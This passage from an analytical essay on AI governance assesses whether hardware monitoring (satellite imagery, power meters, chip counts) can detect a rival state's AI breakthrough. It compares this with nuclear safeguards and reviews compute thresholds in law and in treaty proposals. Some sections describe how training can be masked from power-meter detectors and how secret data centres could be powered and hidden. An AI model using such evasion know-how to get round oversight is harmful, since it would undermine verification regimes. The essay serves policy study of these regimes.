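Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of the lag can differ widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) looked backwards on the Epoch index and calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. Projected forward, the trend for Chinese models as a whole would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a lag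 of a little under nine months.

The same model was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. Estimating a whole country's lag as a single number of months leaves out these differences between tasks.

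Public release dates also understate the leaders' advantage if leading companies hold back their strongest models for longer than followers do. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official release.

#### Which rate fits the measured lags

If G is ten, a lag of seven months requires a × c to be about 50, and a lag of eight months requires about 30. A catch-up rate of 16× combined with compute growth of 2.5× gives 40, so the lag is between seven and eight months. With a catch-up rate of 3× and the same compute growth, a × c is only 7.5 and the lag is about 14 months. The lenient four-month figure would require a × c to be 1,000, which is implausible as a lasting rate.

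Tenfold is a rough figure for G. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but some of the other best followers have unknown budgets. Even so, the broad lags and the comparison of GPT-5 with V4 Pro suggest a rate close to 16×, not 3×, at least for companies that can read one another's papers and use one another's models. At that rate, the hidden site with 1,000 chips could start its run after 15 months instead of three years.

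A hidden group may not have to train a model. If open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by four to eight months, the group can download a model with a given capability long before it could train one on its own chips. The longer waits in the formula apply only to capabilities that nobody releases openly, and such capabilities may become more common. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered on open ones.

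## Detecting a rival's breakthrough from its hardware alone

A government that has estimated how far behind a rival is may also want to stop it from pulling ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let a rival be the only one to have superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that any state making an aggressive bid for it would face preventive sabotage, which could range from covertly spoiling its training runs to physically attacking its data centres. This threat gives states a reason not to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

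MAIM requires early detection because preventive sabotage, unlike retaliation for an attack, has to happen before the rival succeeds. Suppose a rival needs 100 days to train the model that would give it a decisive lead. The government watching it needs 30 days to confirm what it has seen and agree on a response, then 20 days to act, so it has to recognise the run within the first 50 days. Even a clear view of the data centre gives it no warning if it can't tell that run from the rival's other runs.

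### Why large projects are hard to hide

Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a large state project easily, and think burying data centres would be slow and costly. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that frontier development takes billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily.

This is a good argument about the largest sites, but a determined state has some ways around it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, including the servers around them. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power a site of that size without the grid. Rivals might notice the digging for an underground site but be unable to tell it from other underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state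 is actively hiding its chips, nobody can confidently rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Besides monitoring hardware, MAIM's proponents expect states to spy on one another's AI companies, most of which have lax security. They also want states to learn to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.

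### Whether anyone can see the progress itself

Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to make that distinction. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress towards superintelligence. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for a rival's intelligence services to understand it, and the research may be spread over many companies and sites.

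Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025. He cites a report in The Cipher Brief that treated the officials' surprise as a sign that the intelligence agencies had given no proper warning. R1 is good evidence that a country can miss a rival's progress in methods, but weaker evidence about a bid for dominance, because it roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released. OpenAI's sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026 is closer to what Arnold fears, since it happened at a leading company that may have had enough chips for two years.

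In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued that states would struggle to know when a rival's AI development had reached the critical moment. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold to watch for. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise calls MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

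Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal against its alternatives, but a government still has to decide whether it can trust its evidence.

They also propose a specific red line called an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years.

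Months would give the rival's opponents enough time to act if they knew when the recursion had begun. They couldn't learn this from the hardware, because a developer can switch chips from serving customers to running AI researchers without buying anything. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves look to transparency and verification to make red lines more precise, which implies that watching from outside is not enough.

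Mazarr's view of progress makes hardware look somewhat more useful than his criticism of MAIM does. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields. If he is right, a monitor can adjust its chip counts for the usual improvement in methods and be roughly right most of the time. Chip counts are less reliable in the scenario MAIM is meant for, a sudden leap by one side.

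### What a hardware footprint can establish

A count of a rival's chips gives an upper limit on its training compute, as long as the count is complete. Epoch AI describes a case in which American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which then went to China. At Epoch AI's usual figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, those chips would equip a site of about 66 megawatts. A monitor who relied on official sales to China would miss them and set the limit too low.

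Even at a known site, the limit is approximate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI used the site's cooling equipment to estimate a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The top of that range is 2.5 times the bottom, before the monitor makes any assumptions about chip type or run length.

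Satellites are better at showing growth. In April 2025 Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permits for 15. A government could use such images to check a rival's claims about its building programme.

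A complete halt should be visible too, since a site whose cooling has been off for weeks can't be training a large model. A partial halt is much harder to see. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are poorly suited to tracking operations at a finished site, where little changes from one image to the next and parked cars show only that staff are there. Inspectors with access could cut the power to a whole building at a single point and keep checking that it stayed off. Neither method covers chips at undiscovered sites.

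Observers who can see only a rival's hardware can't tell what methods it is using, what the computation is for, or whether it worked. A better method doesn't change the chips or cooling, and a failed training run uses about as much electricity as a successful one. A site that draws steady power around the clock may be mining cryptocurrency rather than doing AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some with capacities as high as 500 megawatts.

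### How much an alarm should change a government's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can quantify this. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of making a leap, meaning an advance big enough to justify sabotage. The government watching it has a hardware alarm, which sounds when the rival buys chips or builds data centres unusually fast. The alarm sounds in 40% of years with a leap and 20% of years without one.

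Chance of a leap after an alarm = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 9.5%

Chance of a leap after silence = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 3.8%

In 1,000 such years, there would be about 50 with a leap. The alarm would sound in 20 of those and in 190 of the 950 ordinary years. A government that acted on every alarm would be wrong about nine times in ten and would still miss 30 of the 50 leaps.

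The table shows what happens if we change the inputs.

| Chance of a leap before looking | Alarm sounds in a leap year | Alarm sounds in an ordinary year | Chance of a leap after an alarm | Chance of a leap after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 20% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 85% | 20% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 51% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 85% | 2% | 69% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

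An alarm is stronger evidence of a leap when false alarms are rarer. The odds of a leap start at 1 to 19. An alarm that catches 40% of leaps and has a 20% false-alarm rate multiplies those odds by 0.40 / 0.20, or 2. Reaching even odds would require a ratio of 19, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 2%. If it stayed at 20%, the chance of a leap after an alarm would be only 21%, even if the alarm caught every leap.

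A year without an alarm is reassuring only if the alarm catches most breakthroughs. A very low false-alarm rate adds little reassurance. In the third row of the table, a government could half believe an alarm but would learn almost nothing from a year without one.

In the last row, the original, weak alarm raises the chance of a breakthrough from 25% to 40%. The hardware evidence still only doubles the odds, as before. Most of the 40% comes from the government's earlier estimate of 25%, which might have been based on a spy's report.

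#### A sharp signal of the wrong thing

Much better detectors exist for some questions. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating the cycle about once a second. Power use rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results, creating a regular rhythm that is absent when chips serve customers. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal.

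When the operator did not try to hide training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. An alarm was therefore at least 96 times as likely when a site was training as when it was not. If there were a 5% chance that a site supposedly serving customers was secretly training, one alarm would raise that chance to 83%, and five minutes without an alarm would lower it to 0.2%.

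Kimpson and colleagues tried eight methods of hiding the rhythm, and only large changes in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, hiding training this way also took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

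Nobody has yet tested the detector on measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set it off. It might also be worse at detecting reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating text. Somebody would have to install the meter, and a rival would allow that only under an agreement.

The larger difficulty is that the meter detects training, and leading developers train models all the time. If a rival trains every year, with or without a leap, even a perfect training detector sounds as often in years with a leap as in years without one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the chance of a leap stays at 5%. Such a meter could work for enforcing a ban on training, because any training would be a violation, but it could not identify which of many legal runs produced a breakthrough.

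### Why commercial building sets off the alarm

Companies build data centres for many reasons unrelated to a bid for dominance. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The purchases would look the same in either case.

Rapid growth is also normal. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about 5× a year, so an alarm that sounded whenever a developer's largest run doubled would sound almost every year. The government could set the alarm only for growth well above the trend, but commercial growth is uneven because a company may receive several delayed shipments at once or open a site that took two years to build.

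Watching more companies produces more false alarms. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models. Suppose a foreign government watches twelve of them, and each sets off the alarm in a fifth of ordinary years, independently of the others. The government would get an average of 2.4 false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. In practice, the companies' building programmes tend to rise and fall together, so the alarms would come in clusters. These would be no easier to interpret, since either a general boom or a coordinated national project might cause one.

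### Why leaps in software don't

An algorithmic breakthrough shows up in hardware monitoring only if it comes with unusual chip purchases or construction. That could happen because the breakthrough needed a much larger training run, or because the developer found a promising method and ordered more chips to exploit it. In the second case, the monitor has a real chance to notice. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The site would be visible for much of that time, so the monitor would see a large project coming but would not know that a discovery had prompted it.

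A developer that already owns enough chips can skip this stage, because it can test a new method and train with it on its existing hardware. An alarm based on growth is therefore most likely to miss leaps by the largest developers, which are also the most likely to make a decisive one. The example assumes that the alarm catches 40% of leaps, which may be too high for these developers.

A developer can make a breakthrough even while it is building data centres more slowly. If a new method halves the compute that its products need, it may postpone a data centre it no longer requires. An alarm based on hardware growth would then be less likely to sound in the year of the breakthrough than in an ordinary year. An alarm based on total hardware would flag this developer, but it would have been sounding for years.

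### Adding more hardware signals

A government could combine several weak signals. If each one doubled the odds of a leap, five together would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability from 5% to 63%. But this works only if the signals are independent in ordinary years. Satellite images, electricity records and chip purchases are not, because one new commercial data centre affects all three. Together they give the government strong evidence that the site exists, but little more evidence of why the rival is building it than the first image gave. To get closer to even odds, the government needs evidence with a different source of error, such as information from people inside the project or tests of what the rival's models can do.

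## The nuclear comparison between material counts and weapon design

Nuclear inspectors also judge what a state could do largely by counting something physical. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, measures stocks of this material and checks that none has gone missing. It doesn't try to measure how skilled a country's bomb designers are.

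People who want to govern AI through its hardware often cite the system of counting nuclear material as a precedent. In this comparison, chips correspond to fissile material and training methods to skill in weapon design.

### How the IAEA counts

The IAEA's unit of account is the significant quantity, which IAEA (2022) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These values allow for material lost in processing.

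The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" of nuclear material to plan inspections. They have to be frequent enough that a state can't divert that much material between two visits, so the right frequency depends on how much a site holds or can produce. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the figure is not the minimum needed for one bomb, although writers often describe it that way.

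Cochran and Paine (1995) criticised the IAEA's values in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They argued that skilled designers need much less material than the IAEA assumes, so its count understates how many weapons a stock could yield. The US Department of Energy also uses a lower value for plutonium, 4 kg, which Moore attributes to different assumptions about the adversary. The same 80 kg of plutonium is therefore ten significant quantities by the IAEA's value and twenty by the department's.

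The IAEA has kept the same values since at least 1980. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspecting about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its member states.

The gap between the two plutonium values is small compared with the gains in AI, where better methods can, in less than a year, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

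### When the method of production changed

Chips are more like uranium enrichment plants than like uranium. Both chips and plants produce more output the longer they run, and both can start another job when they finish one. The enrichment industry has a unit much like the FLOP, the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the work needed to enrich a given amount of uranium to a given level.

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and most reactors need 3% to 5%. The two main isotopes are chemically identical but differ slightly in mass, so enrichment plants turn the uranium into a gas and separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, forces the gas through porous barriers, while centrifuges spin it at high speed. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity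 per separative work unit and modern centrifuges take about 50, a fiftyfold reduction.

France replaced a diffusion plant with a centrifuge plant that can produce 7.5 million SWU a year. At these rates, the new plant needs an average of about 43 megawatts, while a diffusion plant with the same output would need about 2,140 megawatts, the full output of two large nuclear reactors. An observer who didn't know about the change and estimated enrichment capacity from electricity use would get a figure about fifty times too low.

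Centrifuge plants can also be much smaller. A 1960 study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a small secret plant would need about 4 megawatts, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant (National Security Archive, 2012). It would fit in a modest building and be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. Part of this difference in power comes from comparing a small plant with a very large one, but a state that wants a few weapons doesn't need a large one. Four megawatts is less than half the power drawn by a data centre with 10,000 H100s.

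In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Milan (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, making the same comparison. The wartime enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year could have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

#### How the better method spread

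American scientists considered centrifuges during the Second World War but gave up on them because they kept breaking down. The Soviet programme solved the problem with the help of captured German and Austrian specialists. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence learned of this from prisoners who had gone home. One of them, Gernot Zippe, briefed officials in Washington in 1957 and then reproduced his work at the University of Virginia. A government would also be most likely to learn of a rival's new AI training method from people who had worked on it.

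A Union Carbide team of no more than fifteen people built a working set of linked centrifuges within fifteen months. In 1964 the company estimated that a highly industrialised country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, or five if it had some technical knowledge of American work. A country with limited industry would need about nine years on its own, or seven with that knowledge. The knowledge would therefore save two or three years, much as published methods help AI developers catch up.

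Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining obstacle is organisational, since a state must be able to run a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq struggled to do.

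Kemp recommends paying more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, because controlling technology can no longer stop them. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges never built a bomb. He thinks many were satisfied with having the option to build one, and valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed proliferation. Such restraint is less likely in AI because a more capable model is also a better commercial product.

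A state with a diffusion plant had to build a new plant to benefit from centrifuges, so observers could at least look for purchases and construction. An AI developer can load new software onto the chips it already has, which leaves observers less to look for. But control over the supply of chips should hold up better than control over centrifuges did, because nearly any state can make a basic centrifuge, while only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips.

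AI methods also improve faster than enrichment methods did. Engineers demonstrated centrifuges in the 1940s and brought them into industrial use in the 1960s, yet France opened a diffusion plant in 1978 and ran it for decades. At 3× a year, better AI methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of fifty in about three and a half years. At 16× a year, which fits recent followers better, the same reduction would take less than a year and a half.

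### Iraq's overlooked method

Iraq's nuclear programme shows how monitors can see a large site and still misunderstand it. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly by electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this process in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, and abandoned it once diffusion worked.

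The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, report that it was to cost $2 billion to $3 billion and had its own 175-megawatt substation. That is enough power for more than 100,000 H100s. The plant's planned output was enough for one or two bombs a year. During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts identified the site as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. It had no air defences or rings of fences because the army had closed off the entire surrounding area.

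IAEA inspectors were no better informed. Before the war they had visited Iraq's declared research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year, but had inspected little more than a quarter of it. In May 1991 the agency sent a team with much wider powers under a UN resolution. Thorne, who led one of the later missions, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that one of the team's first objectives was to find a suspected centrifuge programme.

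At Tarmiya the team found damaged buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. Iraq said the site made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it had needed far more power than a transformer factory would. Soon afterwards, intelligence suggested electromagnetic separation. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's electromagnetic programme studied the team's photographs, and a defector said he had worked on a huge project of this kind. In late June inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment. Iraq declared the programme on 7 July.

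Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, call the failure to consider this method "a major prewar intelligence error". They blame intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. The experts had judged the process by its performance in the 1940s and had not considered how modern computer controls could improve it. Thorne also objects to calling the process obsolete and advises inspectors not to rule out any possibility.

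Electricity use was an important clue at Tarmiya because it contradicted what Iraq had said about the site. This is encouraging for hardware monitoring, but a data centre that secretly trains a model with a new method needs no more power than one that serves customers. If its operator claimed only to serve customers, an inspector would find no contradiction in its power use.

The slow pace of the work also gave the outside world time to recover from its mistake. Iraq started on electromagnetic separation in 1982, and Davis and Kay estimated that nine years later it was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. A developer with enough chips and a new training method might need only a few months to train a model.

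#### Correcting too far

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war, and the lesson they drew from that error contributed to a later overestimate. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report, reviews their record. In November 1990 the agencies expected Iraq to need until the late 1990s to build a weapon. After the war they found that Iraq had been much closer than they thought and had hidden a sophisticated programme from them.

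In 2002 most US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges and set aside evidence that they suited rockets better. For example, the tubes had the same dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had already declared. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story. Investigators later found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

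A government that has missed one breakthrough in AI methods could make the same mistake. It might treat every chip purchase as a sign of another breakthrough, and a rival's commercial explanation for the purchase as further evidence of deception.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to use chips to verify compliance with AI rules, lists several similarities between fissile material and advanced chips. Both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain. The survey also lists differences, and the histories of weapon design and enrichment show others.

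| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main physical input | Countable and expensive | Countable and expensive | Yes |
| Commercial supply | Four companies have over 99% of enrichment capacity | A few companies make advanced chips | Yes |
| Detection at a border | Sensors can pick up radiation | Chips emit nothing distinctive | No |
| Saving from skill | Limited, since every bomb needs some material | Several orders of magnitude so far | No |
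| Making another copy | Takes more material | Takes almost no effort | No |
| Proof of success | A test explosion, detectable from far away | An internal test on a few chips | No |

Design skill is a smaller problem for nuclear inspectors because they can allow for it once. If they set the significant quantity low enough, dividing a country's stock by it gives a lasting upper limit on its number of weapons. No such quantity exists for AI. Better methods probably cut the compute needed for a given result several-thousandfold between 2012 and 2023, and nobody knows how much further they can improve. An amount of compute that seems safely low today may be too high in a few years.

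Someone who steals a bomb design still needs nuclear material for every bomb, whereas someone who steals a copy of a trained model gets the result of all the compute that went into it. The number of chips the thief has still limits how many copies can run at once, but counting those chips can't show whether the thief has the model.

Partly finished products create a similar problem in both fields. The World Nuclear Association notes that enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade takes relatively little extra work, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel therefore has a head start. So do users of an open-weight model, because its developer has already done the pretraining. But copies of a model that anyone can download can't be counted the way the IAEA can account for each kilogram of fuel.

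Perhaps the most important difference is that nuclear monitors have a separate way to detect progress in design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of 300 stations that detects the waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests, and analysts use the readings to locate each test. A test reveals that a design works, which a count of material can't establish. An AI developer, by contrast, finds out that a method works by reading a loss figure or a set of scores inside its own building. The public learned of OpenAI's sharp improvement in pretraining in 2026 because the company published its figures.

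### Who uses the analogy and who rejects it

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Some propose controlling chips as governments control fissile material. One example is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which is modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. Others borrow from nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with MAIM. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

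Baker makes the most detailed case that nuclear verification offers useful lessons. His case covers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, and he argues that the main obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies may object to revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. By his rough calculations, direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower. These conclusions depend on preparation, above all on developing inspection methods that protect trade secrets.

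Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure. An earlier version of the IAEA's safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, other countries discovered the weapons programme, or its government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. Governments greatly strengthened the system after it failed in Iraq, and Baker concludes that AI verification could likewise start out incomplete and improve. The argument is convincing about finding and inspecting chips, but even a perfect inspection would not show how much capability the chips provide.

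Some works in Hatz's review draw warnings from the nuclear case. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even under comparable security, which would leave rival teams close behind. Boudreaux and colleagues study the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would take the same view of an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead.

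Critics think the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz names Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour among those who object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart points to AI's digital nature, which makes it hard to detect. Several critics add that private companies lead AI development, and Sepasspour says that AI is moving quickly in an uncertain direction. Boudreaux and colleagues, who draw on nuclear history themselves, note that people disagree much more about the risks of AI than about those of nuclear weapons.

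Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show which policies would fail if governments copied them. This is a good defence of studying the nuclear case, but in making it Hatz concedes much of the critics' argument against copying nuclear policy directly.

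The IAEA's significant quantity would not transfer well to AI. Baker notes that a rule based on training compute would ideally be updated as methods improve, so that it continues to cover the same dangerous projects. The IAEA's experience suggests this could be hard. It has kept its value for plutonium at 8 kg despite decades of criticism, partly because a lower value would mean more inspections than its members want to pay for. An AI inspectorate would have to get a lower threshold approved every year or two.

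## Lower thresholds and limits on research

A compute threshold covers less and less as methods improve, so a government that relies on one has to either keep lowering it or slow the research that makes it obsolete. Some laws already use compute thresholds, but the best-developed plan for limiting research is a draft treaty.

### The thresholds in current law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. State officials review the threshold every year, but only the legislature can change it.

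The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

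Both laws rely on developers to add up their own FLOP. Lowering the threshold is therefore fairly easy, since more companies have to file reports but inspectors don't have to find hidden buildings. Rival states would not trust each other's reports, so under a treaty inspectors would also have to find and check smaller sites each time the threshold was lowered.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic supported SB 53, but IT之家 reports that the company regarded the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. In June 2026 its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government, proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would apply to developers that train models with more compute than that and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their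 models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that transparency alone is no longer sufficient, so the framework goes further than the state laws. The framework would still cover very few companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

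McCandlish returned to the lower threshold in December, when he disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had fallen outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone.

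The financial test exempts small companies, but some of them build capable models. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took too little compute to reach either the European threshold or Anthropic's.

### How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated

Suppose a dangerous capability took 10^26 FLOP when California enacted its law. If methods improve 3× a year, it will take 10^25 by October 2027, and Anthropic's threshold will stop covering it. At 16× a year, which fits recent followers better, the compute needed had already fallen to 10^25 FLOP by the end of July 2026, within two months of Anthropic's proposal. A yearly review would not keep up with the faster rate, because the threshold would be sixteen times too high just before each revision.

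As clusters grow, a fixed threshold also covers more models each year that don't need monitoring. Llama 3.1 405B is still above 10^25 FLOP, although DeepSeek soon matched it with far less compute. Epoch AI has projected how many notable models will pass various thresholds, and cautions that the total number of models above a threshold is likely to exceed its count as the threshold falls further behind the frontier.

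The next table shows how far the threshold would have to fall to keep covering a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The chip counts assume H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days.

| Years from now | Threshold at 3× a year | Chips needed | Threshold at 16× a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | 1,800 |
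| 2 | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.9×10^23 FLOP | 110 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 FLOP | 1,100 | 2.4×10^22 FLOP | 7 |

After one year, even at the slower rate, the sites are too small for satellites to find reliably. There are also far more of them than there are large sites.

Eventually the monitor would have to watch ordinary computers. A gaming computer a tenth as fast as an H100 would perform about 1.3×10^21 FLOP in a year of training. That would be enough to reach the same capability after ten years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, or four years at 16×. The real wait is probably longer, because many efficiency gains appear only in large runs. At 1.5× a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues gave for small runs, it would be 28 years.

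*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments can control AI chips without watching everyone's devices. It cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, more than any government could secretly link together. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. The argument is convincing for today's frontier models, but as algorithms improve, training an equally capable model will take less compute and so a smaller share of the world's devices. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, 5% would become 0.05% in a little over four years.

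### A treaty that limits research

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits on research as well as computing. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit slightly below what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

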